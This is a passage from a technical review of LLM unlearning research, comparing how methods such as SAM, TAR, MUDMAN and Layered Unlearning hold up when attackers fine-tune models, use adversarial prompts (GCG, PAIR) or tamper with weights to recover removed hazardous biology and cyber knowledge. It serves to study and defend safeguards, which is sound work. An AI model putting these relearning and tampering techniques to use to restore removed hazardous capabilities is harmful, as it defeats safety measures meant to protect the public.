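Every smoothing method beat plain NPO under every attack, and SAM was the best or tied for best each time. NPO scores 26% with or without SAM before any attack, so the two differ only under attack. This is cleaner evidence than the relearning results for latent adversarial training, where the hardened models started with lower scores.

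SAM gives less protection when the attacker has more distinct samples. Plain NPO ends at 63% after either three epochs on 20 samples or one epoch on 60, which amount to the same number of training examples. With SAM, the model ends at 41% in the first case and 55% in the second. SAM's advantage over NPO shrinks from 13 points to 11 to 8 as the number of samples rises from 20 to 40 to 60. Sixty samples is still a small dataset, but it was enough for the SAM model to regain about three quarters of what it had lost.

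The results for randomised smoothing also bear on whether an adversary needs to search for the worst case, which latent adversarial unlearning left open. With 40 samples, random changes to the weights did as well as SAM. After three epochs on 20 samples, they left accuracy at 58%, while SAM kept it to 41%. This favours searching, at least in weight space, but SAM also beat the gradient penalty by 16 points in that test, even though the two minimise the same quantity to first order. The table gives no standard errors, so the differences between the smoothing methods are less reliable than the difference between all of them and plain NPO.

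Two models that both score 26% may also have forgotten different amounts, because multiple-choice accuracy stops falling once a model is guessing. If SAM made the forget-set text much less probable than plain NPO did, the fine-tuning would have to raise that probability further, and the SAM model would recover more slowly even if its loss were no flatter. Comparing the models' prediction loss on the forget set before the attack would show whether this happened.

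SAM also helped two other unlearning methods, GradDiff much more than RMU. GradDiff, which is gradient ascent plus a retain loss, had an accuracy of 55% without SAM and 35% with it after one epoch of relearning on 20 samples. After three epochs, its accuracy was 64% without SAM and 47% with it. RMU's accuracy after relearning was between 61% and 64% without SAM and between 58% and 60% with it.

Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's small gain to a mismatch in layers, since RMU changes only three layers while the attacker can change all 32. In support, they found that perturbing layers 1 to 7 during training gave more robustness than perturbing layers 5 to 7. The mismatch in losses described above would also explain why GradDiff and NPO gained far more than RMU. Both explanations may be right. An experiment could separate them by keeping RMU's layers but letting the simulated attacker minimise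 the prediction loss.

RMU models kept far more general ability, scoring 57% on MMLU compared with 42% for NPO with SAM. The NPO with SAM models were the most robust in this experiment, but their general ability was badly damaged.

### Books, news, unrelated data and jailbreaks

Fan and colleagues used MUSE to test whether relearning restored the wording of the forgotten texts and the knowledge in them. Before relearning, models trained with and without SAM scored nearly the same.

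| Score after relearning | News, wording | News, knowledge | Books, wording | Books, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 62.9 | 99.6 | 58.3 |
| NPO | 56.6 | 57.6 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| NPO with SAM | 51.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 38.3 |

SAM lowered all four scores by 3 to 9 points, but most of the forgotten material came back in every case. Plain NPO had removed little knowledge of the news articles, since its score was already 43.9 before the attack. Relearning raised that score by 13.7 points without SAM and by 12.5 with it. The number of relearning samples is unclear, because the paper's text gives 75 to 125 and a figure caption gives 200 to 600.

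The results depended heavily on ρ. With ρ at 0.001, relearning on the books brought back slightly more of the wording than it did with plain NPO, 70.9 compared with 67.5. With ρ at 0.1, it brought back less, 53.0, but the score on retained knowledge dropped from 34.7 to 23.9. This model had forgotten the books completely before the attack, so its problem appears to be the loss of knowledge it was supposed to keep. Fan and colleagues instead describe the larger value as preventing the model from forgetting.

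They also fine-tuned the WMDP models on data with no hazardous content: news stories (AGNews), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and film reviews (SST2). With all three datasets, NPO with SAM preserved the unlearning better than plain NPO. This matters because ordinary users of an open model may undo the unlearning by accident while adapting the model to another task.

Attackers can mix these kinds of data, however. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared fine-tuning on retain data, on forget data and on both together, for RMU, NPO and its own method. The mixture recovered the most from every method, and some models that had looked robust to retain data alone recovered most of the forgotten content once forget data was added. If the same pattern holds for SAM, neither of the two kinds of relearning data that Fan and colleagues used is the attacker's best choice on its own.

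Finally, Fan and colleagues tried adversarial prompts from a strengthened version of GCG. Plain NPO lost a significant part of its forgetting, while NPO with SAM and NPO with randomised smoothing lost none, even though no training had involved attacks on the prompt. In this test, training with random changes to the weights worked as well as training with SAM's worst-case changes.

To see why, they compared each model's predictions with the original model's, one output token at a time. Plain NPO had barely changed the predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, so an attacker who gets the model to produce those tokens can let it continue from there. Smoothing changed the predictions for the early tokens too. This is a plausible explanation, but GCG may also have lacked a usable gradient, as it may have with RMU.

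### A hundred epochs instead of three

The most demanding independent test is by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They unlearned a set of facts from Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned the result on 80% of those facts and tested it on the other 20%, so that the attack couldn't just teach the model the answers. On WMDP, the attack ran for 100 epochs, and they reported the best accuracy it reached, averaged over ten-epoch windows to reduce noise. On Years, a dataset of twentieth-century events and their dates, the attack ran for 30 epochs.

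Two of the methods in the table are new here. MLP Breaking trains the model so that its MLP outputs on forget-set text point away from their original directions. CIR is added to other methods and filters out the most common directions in the activations and gradients before each update.

| Accuracy after relearning (%) | Cyber | Cyber, SAM | Biology | Biology, SAM | Years | Years, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
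| GA | 57.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 64.3 | 65.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 36.9 |

The original model scored 57.6% on cyber, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on Years. NPO with SAM therefore recovered completely on cyber and almost completely on biology. Across GA, NPO and RMU, SAM lowered final accuracy by an average of 1.3 points. Xiao and colleagues call its benefits limited and inconsistent.

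The comparison was slightly unfair to SAM. Unlearning stopped when the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by a set amount, which differed between methods. For cyber, that loss had risen by 58% in the plain NPO model but only 10% in the SAM model. The SAM model reached chance accuracy with much less damage, but there may also have been less unlearning to undo.

The test sets are also small, with about 29 biology questions (a fifth of 144) and about 41 cyber questions (a fifth of 203), so differences of several points could be due to chance. The row for MLP Breaking with SAM but without CIR has identical results for cyber and Years, down to the last digit. This looks like a copying error, so the table above leaves that row out.

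SAM looks better in some of the combinations with CIR. It lowered RMU's biology score from 47.6% to 33.0% and MLP Breaking's cyber score from 37.2% to 28.5%. Both results beat those of the paper's own method, Minor Component Unlearning, which scored 39.5% and 31.6%. The paper's discussion doesn't mention this. But the RMU model lost 6.5 points on MMLU when SAM was added, and SAM made MLP Breaking slightly worse on biology.

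The simplest way to reconcile these results with those of Fan and colleagues is that SAM slows relearning without stopping it. A calculation that Xiao and colleagues use to explain CIR shows how this could happen. Suppose the attacker's loss is a quadratic bowl with its bottom at the original weights, and has curvature a along the direction in which unlearning moved the model. With learning rate η, the share of the unlearning that survives T steps of relearning is

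$$(1-\eta a)^T \approx e^{-\eta a T}$$

With η = 0.001, a curvature of 100 leaves about 35% after 10 steps, while a curvature of 1 leaves 99% after 10 steps and 37% after 1,000. Flattening therefore makes the attack take about a hundred times as many steps, but doesn't prevent it. The formula only illustrates why one epoch and a hundred epochs can give such different results. It doesn't directly describe SAM, which flattens the forget loss around the *unlearned* weights.

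Xiao and colleagues also offer a different diagnosis. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations on the forget set, and ordinary unlearning mostly changes the model along those directions. Relearning reverses these changes first, often by more than 90%. In their view, SAM doesn't prevent this, because it smooths the loss without controlling which directions unlearning changes the model along.

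*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) stayed closer to the original set-up, again using Zephyr-7B, NPO and WMDP's biology questions. Plain NPO's accuracy rose from 26% to 63% after relearning on 60 samples, as Fan and colleagues had found. After three epochs, however, it rose to 51%, compared with 63% in their paper, so the two attacks were probably not identical. A new method called BECON kept accuracy at 26% after three epochs and 36% with 60 samples. SAM's corresponding figures in the earlier paper were 41% and 55%. The difference is large even allowing for a weaker attack, but the two methods can't be ranked reliably until they are tested against the same one.

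### Hallucinated objects in multimodal models

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies sharpness-aware unlearning to models that describe images. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture, such as a fork on an empty table. An existing method, EFUF, treats descriptions of these missing objects as a forget set. It scores how well each described object matches the image, applies gradient ascent to the poor matches and trains normally on the good ones. The paper's method, SARE, uses the same data but applies gradient ascent at the worst nearby weights, as SAM does. It computes the retain losses at the unperturbed weights.

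The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the image. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl are open models with 7 billion parameters.

| Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | LLaVA, EFUF | LLaVA, SARE | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| After relearning on 140 samples | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
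| After ordinary fine-tuning | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |
| With prompts demanding every object | 50.5 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 37.5 |

The ordinary fine-tuning trained a low-rank adapter on about 10,000 samples from the original training data. SARE started from a lower rate than EFUF, so the rises are more informative than the final scores, but SARE did better on both. Relearning raised LLaVA's rate by 7.1 points with EFUF and 0.2 with SARE, and mPLUG-Owl's by 15.5 points with EFUF and 8.5 with SARE. SARE also had the smaller rise on both models in the other two tests.

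SARE did less well on POPE, a test in which the model answers questions about whether particular objects are in an image. Under the demanding prompts, LLaVA's score fell from 86.7 to 67.7 with SARE and from 85.9 to 68.5 with EFUF, so SARE gave no extra protection on this test. Training for longer than one epoch also made mPLUG-Owl's POPE score collapse, even though its captions mentioned fewer absent objects. Fang and colleagues conclude that the model was losing its ability to recognize what was in the picture.

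Gradient ascent is the case where the attacker SAM assumes matches the real one, so a good result here fits the theory. But the experiment is a poor guide to unlearning hazardous knowledge, because a hallucination is an unwanted behavior rather than a fact, and a model that has stopped hallucinating forks hasn't lost any information an attacker would want.

### Whether flatness is the cause

There is little direct evidence for the explanation of SAM's results, though the results could be real even if the explanation were wrong. Fan and colleagues plotted the prediction loss on the forget set as they moved the weights in two random directions. The loss surface was sharp around the plain NPO model and much smoother around all five smoothed versions. On the retain set, the surfaces looked alike. For RMU, perturbing more layers during training produced a smoother surface and a more robust model.

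A surface can look smooth in two random directions and still drop steeply in the direction a relearning attack takes, because the attack follows the gradient through a space of 7 billion dimensions. Because measuring sharpness takes so much computation, Fang and colleagues instead used the drop in performance under relearning and fine-tuning as a proxy. This makes the argument circular, since flatness is meant to explain that drop.

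Some evidence also suggests that ordinary unlearning doesn't always end in an isolated sharp minimum. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) looked for curves in weight space that join different unlearned models. On TOFU, with GA, GradDiff and NPO, it found curves along which every intermediate model had forgotten about equally well, and it describes the solutions as points in one flat valley. The sharpness account could still be right, because a valley with a flat floor can have steep sides, and relearning would climb the side. But the result does show that how sharp a minimum looks depends on the direction in which one measures. Measuring the forget loss along the path of an actual relearning attack would be more informative than either kind of plot, and would take no further training if checkpoints from the attack had been saved.

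## Experiments that simulate relearning during unlearning

SAM's simulated attacker takes a single step of length 0.01, while someone fine-tuning a model to recover forgotten knowledge takes hundreds of much longer steps. A developer can narrow that gap by running a real fine-tuning attack inside the training loop. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), whose simulated attacker takes 64 steps. According to the earlier estimate for Adam, the first of those steps moves the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 1.8, or 180 times the length of SAM's step.

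### Attacking a copy of the model

TAR starts from a model that has already unlearned in an ordinary way. Tamirisa and colleagues used Random Mapping, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations for each hazardous token towards that token's own random vector. TAR then minimises

$$\lambda_{TR}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\ell_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and ℓ_TR is low when the attack has failed. The loop runs as follows.

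1. Copy the model and pick an attack from a prepared list. For biology, the list combines three kinds of training data with two learning rates.
2. Fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, using 80% of the forget set.
3. Every few steps along the way, compute ℓ_TR on a batch from the other 20%, and its gradient at the copy's current weights. One attack therefore stands in for attacks of many lengths.
4. Add up these gradients and discard the copy.
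5. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at the original weights. This loss combines next-word prediction with a penalty for changing the activations on retain text.
6. Update the original weights with both gradients, and repeat 750 times.

An obvious choice for ℓ_TR is the attacker's prediction loss with its sign flipped. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss jump in the first few steps, but the loss then quickly fell again. They had more success with entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Training the attacked copy to have high entropy eventually made the model resist the simulated attacks from start to finish.

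### The first-order approximation

Step 6 uses gradients from the copy's weights to change the original's. To see what this assumes, write the attacked weights as θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is everything the attack changed. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

$$\left(I + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} g$$

where g is the gradient of ℓ_TR at the attacked weights. The derivative of Δ describes how the attack would have gone from a slightly different starting point. Computing it means differentiating through all 64 fine-tuning steps, which takes second derivatives and a great deal of memory. TAR treats Δ as a constant, so the derivative is zero and g applies directly to the original weights. SAM, the one-step case, makes the same simplification.

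Suppose the model had only one weight, and the attacker ran plain gradient descent with learning rate η on a quadratic loss with curvature a. Moving the starting weight by 1 would move the final weight, after K steps, by

$$(1-\eta a)^K$$

The approximation always takes this value to be 1. With ηa = 0.01 and 64 steps, the true value is 0.53, so the approximation gets the direction right but overestimates the size. With ηa = 0.1, the true value is 0.001, so changing the starting weight barely affects where the attack ends. The approximation is therefore most accurate for attacks that stop well before they converge, but a real attacker can continue until the model has relearned the knowledge.

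In one 1,000-step attack on TAR's biology model, the attacker's prediction loss never fell below 7. The same attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss of a model trained with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, into the range where knowledge returns. Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attack during training from 8 to 64 steps, and longer simulated attacks gave protection that lasted longer in the test.

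### What TAR withstood

Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology and 24 each on chemistry and cyber. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and the attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, averaged over the attacks.

| Accuracy (%) | Original model | RMU | RMU after attacks | TAR | TAR after attacks |
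|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU lost most of its unlearning under the attacks, while TAR kept most of it but lowered scores on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 points. Weak attacks don't explain the difference on biology, because if more than about four of the 26 attacks had failed outright against RMU, its average would have been below the observed 64.9%.

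A real attacker needs only one attack to work, and an average across attacks can hide one that does. TAR's average 7-point rise in biology accuracy could come from 26 attacks that each recovered a little, or from four that recovered everything and 22 that recovered nothing. A few large failures seem more likely. Tamirisa and colleagues report that accuracy stayed near chance for nearly all attacks, but that TAR protected unevenly against low-rank adapters and against some learning rates not used in its training.

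TAR also seems to work partly by making fine-tuning destructive. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out Random Mapping, the model's biology score fell from 47.3% before the attacks to an average of 35.5% after them. They also report that when TAR resists an attack, the attacked model's general ability is low. They consider this acceptable because the attacker has to deal with the damage, but an honest user whose data happened to contain some forget-set text would have to deal with it too. Fine-tuning on clean economics texts did not cause this damage. It raised economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, and hazardous biology accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, but that test used a learning rate ten times lower than the lowest in the simulated attacks.

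TAR's protection depends closely on which attacks it simulates. Early versions failed against an attacker who trained on both harmless text and the forget set, one after the other. Biology accuracy after this attack was 58.7% when TAR's training included no attack of this kind and 29.7% when it did. Including one also lowered the average accuracy over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is encouraging for developers who can anticipate the attack, but those who release a model's weights must do so before the attacker chooses a method.

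Robustness also depended on the order of the attacker's data, which an attacker can easily reshuffle. In the first release of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper, a software bug caused the test attacks to reuse data orders from training. Qi and colleagues found that robustness at 1,000 steps varied with the order, and Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this after fixing the bug. Protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable after that.

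Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a version of TAR to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against this version, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that attackers can often get past this kind of safeguard without any fine-tuning.

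### MUDMAN

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the attacked copy but changed how training uses it. They suspect that ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the network that hold the knowledge without erasing them. A part that is off no longer affects the output, so it receives no gradient and training can't change it further. Fine-tuning a copy switches the part back on, and the gradient computed on that copy can then be used to identify which weights still need to change. A latent adversary has a similar effect in NPO when it makes the model likely to produce a text again after that text's weight in the loss has vanished.

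TAR completes a whole attack before each update, while MUDMAN runs attack and defence side by side.

1. Every few rounds, replace the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.
2. Compute the main model's gradient on retain text, blend it into a running average of earlier ones, and use that average to update the main model.
3. Fine-tune the adversary for one step on forget-set text.
4. Compute the unlearning gradient on the same text at the adversary's weights.
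5. Divide this gradient by its length.
6. Set it to zero for every weight where its sign differs from that of the running average.
7. Apply what is left to the main model.

Step 5 is **gradient normalisation**. Gradients shrink late in unlearning, which slows progress, and normalising them keeps the strength of unlearning constant. Sondej and colleagues measured its effect on Pythia-14M, a tiny model that they trained to forget how to write Python. After relearning, the model's prediction loss on Python was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 with it. A higher loss is better here because it means the model recovered less of its ability to write Python.

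Step 6 is **disruption masking**, which is meant to prevent damage to general ability instead of repairing it afterwards. Let u be the unlearning gradient and r the retain gradient. A small step of size α against u changes the retain loss by about

$$-\alpha \sum_i u_i r_i$$

If u_i and r_i have the same sign, updating that weight lowers the retain loss, and masking keeps only those updates. For example, if u is (0.6, −0.8) and r is (0.1, 0.5), the full step would raise the retain loss by 0.34α. Masking removes the update to the second weight, and the remaining step lowers the retain loss by 0.06α. Unlearning is slower, however, because the masked step makes only 36% as much progress on the forget loss.

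This reasoning holds only for small steps and for text that resembles the retain set. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that masking doesn't prevent all the damage. When they trained a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it also became worse at recalling that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used a similar fact about Rome to decide what to mask, but the weights that mattered for Rome didn't exactly match those for Madrid. Masking whole rows and columns of a weight matrix worked better than masking single weights, and cut the unwanted effect from 33% to 5% of the intended one. They built the CIR filtering method on this finding, and Xiao and colleagues later combined it with SAM.

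### How much of MUDMAN's gain comes from the simulated attacker

Sondej and colleagues claim in their abstract that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%, though they don't specify the measure in the main text. They tested unlearning of Python and molecular biology in three models, with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. MUDMAN beat their version of TAR in every case.

They then removed one component at a time. Disruption masking accounted for most of the improvement over TAR. The simulated attacker and normalisation usually helped, but in some set-ups removing one of them made no clear difference. All three components helped on WMDP's biology questions, which only the largest model could answer above chance before unlearning. When the aim was to remove a tendency towards cruelty instead of removing knowledge, the simulated attacker didn't help. The improvement over TAR is therefore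 better evidence for careful updates than for adversarial training.

Masking may matter so much because it leaves less damage for relearning to repair. Across 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that fine-tuning reversed only the unlearning that happened after the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. They think relearning works by repairing general knowledge that unlearning broke. But they chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it needs checking on new runs.

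The comparison used a simplified TAR with a single loop and no initial unlearning stage. Leaving out that stage may not have mattered much, since TAR's biology accuracy after attack in the original paper was 35.5% without it and 35.2% with it. The effect of the single loop is harder to assess, because the loop also replaced TAR's varied list of attacks.

A more serious limitation is the test attack. Sondej and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fixed learning rate, for roughly 60 to 150 updates. An automated search then tuned each method, over hundreds of trials, to resist this same attack. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but gives little idea of how they would do against an attack not used in the search. Sondej and colleagues also tried relearning with low-rank adapters. The results were unpredictable, probably because some adapters had a lucky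 starting point, so they dropped this test. However, an attacker can try several adapters and keep the best.

### Unlearning in layers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) try to explain why relearning some forgotten facts brings back others that weren't in the fine-tuning data. They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses the whole forget set, so fine-tuning on any part of the set disables the inhibitor for all of it. Layered Unlearning is designed to create several inhibitors instead, and it doesn't simulate an attacker.

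One experiment splits the forget set into three folds, A, B and C. Training first unlearns A while preserving B and C, then unlearns A and B while preserving C, and finally unlearns all three. In the first stage, the model has to suppress A with inhibitors that don't affect B or C, so relearning B or C later shouldn't bring A back. Inhibitors from later stages may suppress several folds at once, so relearning A may still bring back B and C.

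In a toy classifier with two folds, A and B, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, compared with 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A restored accuracy on B to 93% after ordinary unlearning and 96% after layered unlearning, so layered unlearning gave no protection in that direction.

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B with RMU, randomly splitting 735 WMDP questions into three folds. The attacker fine-tuned the model on one or two folds, using either the multiple-choice questions or raw text on the same material, and the researchers tested it on a fold the attacker didn't have.

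| Accuracy on the unseen fold (%) | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearn C, test A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| Relearn B, test A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| Relearn B and C, test A | 43 | 34 | 54 | 47 |
| Relearn A, test B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| Relearn A, test C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

Layering protected A, and it gave B a little protection against an attacker who relearned C (accuracy on B was 34% instead of 39% with questions, and 42% instead of 44% with raw text). When the attacker relearned A, layering gave B and C no real protection, and accuracy on them rose about as high as with ordinary RMU, and usually higher. Raw text was the stronger attack, and text from both later folds recovered most of the accuracy on A that it recovered with ordinary RMU. With four folds and raw text from the last three, accuracy on A reached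 51%, compared with 55% for ordinary RMU. Layering protected A better on Years, the dataset of historical dates, where raw text from B and C left accuracy on A at 32% instead of 59%. With SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, layering helped in both directions.

Before any attack, the layered RMU model scored only 15% on fold A. With 245 questions, that is far enough below the 25% expected by chance to suggest that the model could still identify some of the right answers. The low score affects the paper's recovery rate, which divides the points regained by the layered model by the points regained by the ordinary one, because the calculation treats any starting score below 25% as 25%. After relearning fold C, the layered model scored 26% on fold A. The calculation counts this as a gain of 1 point, against 16 for the ordinary model, which gives a recovery rate of 6%. Counted from the actual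 15%, the gain is 11 points and the rate is 69%. The lower rate is a fair guide to what an attacker gains, since a model that scores 26% is of no use, but it understates how much relearning changed the model's answers.

The protection also depends on which data the attacker has. Qian and colleagues always withheld at least one whole fold, but they split the data at random, so an attacker who gathered a random sample of the same material would probably have examples from every fold, including A.

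### When the real attacker differs

The three methods can't be ranked from their published scores, because the researchers used different models and different attacks.

| | TAR | MUDMAN | Layered Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacker | 64 steps of fine-tuning, with varied data and two learning rates | One copy, fine-tuned step by step and regularly replaced | None |
| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters | About 1 billion | 7 billion |
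| Test attacks | Up to 26, each of 500 steps | One fixed attack of 60 to 150 updates | Five to eight epochs on the other folds |
| Reported weak points | Low-rank adapters, some unfamiliar learning rates, more than 500 steps | Unpredictable results with low-rank adapters | Attackers who hold the first fold or use raw text |

TAR was tested on the broadest range of unfamiliar data, including biology texts that its simulated attackers never used. Layered Unlearning was tested in the stricter way that Xiao and colleagues used, in which the attacker relearns some facts and the researcher then asks the model about others. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run such a test on MUDMAN.

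Poorly chosen **learning rates** often make unlearning look more robust than it is. *Distance Is Not Enough*, which compared relearning attacks on TOFU, reports that too low a rate recovers nothing and too high a rate destroys the model. The choice of optimiser mattered even more, and three of the paper's five settings did not amount to an attack. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning usually succeeds at rates between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. TAR's simulated attackers use rates within that range. Qian and colleagues tested Layered Unlearning at 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower limit. They point out that this rate was enough to break ordinary RMU and SimNPO, but a hardened model may require a stronger attack. *RepSelect* (2026) offers a better procedure, tuning the learning rate until recovery levels off within ten epochs.

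Some evaluations, including *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, use the same fixed attack on every model and claim only to rank the models. The TRIAGE paper justifies this by saying that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Even if that is true, a stronger attack might change the ranking. TRIAGE's attack trains low-rank adapters, and TAR's protection against such attacks was uneven, so TAR could rank lower under this attack than under full fine-tuning.

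Of the three, only TAR has direct evidence on longer attacks. Its protection lasted for 500 steps, about eight times as many as its simulated attacks used. That is an achievement, but anyone who can fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model can easily run that many.

An attacker may also train on a different objective. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models to reproduce the original model's internal activations on forget-set text, which is possible whenever the original weights are public. This reversed nearly all the unlearning from gradient ascent, but less of the unlearning from MLP Breaking with CIR. Designing an attack around a particular defence doesn't always help. The attack built to counter the method in *RepSelect* recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. TAR, MUDMAN and Layered Unlearning were tested only against ordinary fine-tuning in their own papers, so their resistance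 to attacks with other objectives is unknown.

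## Benchmarks that compare hardened and ordinary unlearning

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own new methods with attacks they chose themselves. A benchmark runs the same attacks on many methods, which makes the results easier to compare. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran 11 attacks on 65 models. They produced 64 of them by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget WMDP's biology material with eight methods and saving eight checkpoints from each run. The 65th was a version of TAR that Tamirisa and colleagues had released.

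Two of the eight methods, TAR and RMU+LAT, have an adversarial term. RMU+LAT adds targeted latent adversarial training to RMU. The other six are ordinary methods, including RMU itself and GradDiff (gradient ascent plus a retain loss).

- **RepNoise** pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise.
- **ELM** trains the model to write about the subject like someone who knows nothing about it.
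- **Representation rerouting (RR)** turns activations on hazardous text at right angles to their original directions.
- **PB&J** removes directions in activation space that matter a lot for the forget set and little for other text.

### Attacks that have to work on every question

Five of the attacks change only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt search for tokens using gradients, BEAST searches using the model's token probabilities, PAIR uses a second language model to propose wordings, and the fifth is a prefix written by hand. The other six tamper with the model. One shifts the embeddings, one shifts the activations at layer 5, one deletes 15% of the weights, and three fine-tune the model on Wikipedia text or biology papers.

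Every attack is universal, meaning that a single suffix, perturbation or fine-tuned model must work on all the test questions. For the attacks without fine-tuning, Che and colleagues used 64 held-out biology questions. Using universal attacks addresses much of the earlier concern about soft prompts, that an attack might supply the answer itself. One fixed vector can't specify B for one question and D for the next, so a large rise in accuracy has to come from the model's own processing of each question.

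A universal attack can improve a model's test scores without recovering unlearned knowledge. The best input attack raised the original model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, although that model had not undergone unlearning. A rise of 7 or 8 points in an unlearned model may therefore include some of this effect as well as recovered knowledge.

### The unlearning score

To decide which checkpoint should represent each method, Che and colleagues computed an unlearning score. Write W₀ and W for the accuracy on WMDP biology before and after unlearning, and U₀ and U for general ability before and after:

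$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

General ability is a weighted average. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which rates longer written answers and so also measures fluency, counts for half. The overall score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that guesses on hazardous biology and has lost nothing else. RMU, for instance, lost 0.44 on WMDP and 0.06 in general ability, so its score is 0.38/0.45, or 0.84.

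The score does not measure robustness, so it selects the checkpoint that performs best before any attack, which may not be the one that performs best afterwards.

| | WMDP biology before attack (%) | Best input attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
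| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Adding the adversary to RMU brought no visible gain. RMU+LAT did worse than RMU before the attacks, under the best input attack, and under the best tampering attack. The input attack raised accuracy by 8 points for RMU and 7 for RMU+LAT, and the tampering attack raised it by 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU+LAT.

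TAR resisted tampering far better than any other method. Its largest rise in the table was 8 points, though the paper's text mentions one fine-tuning attack that gained more than 10. But its MT-Bench score of 0.12 means it could barely hold a conversation, and Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for that reason. This seems a little harsh, because GradDiff's model was about as badly damaged, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, and it regained 42 points. Damage alone doesn't necessarily make a model hard to fine-tune, so TAR's training must have contributed something. The listed settings are also lighter than those of the original TAR, with 200 updates instead of 750 and a simulated attacker that takes 16 steps instead of 64.

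Fine-tuning worked very quickly on the other methods. With six of the eight, a single gradient step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points. One step on harmless text can't have taught the models that much, so the knowledge was still in the weights. The paper's headline claim is that 16 steps are enough to undo the best methods, but its appendix lists 25 to 50 steps for four of the nine fine-tuning settings, so some of the highest scores may have taken longer. The single-step result doesn't depend on those settings.

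### Why the first LAT study came out differently

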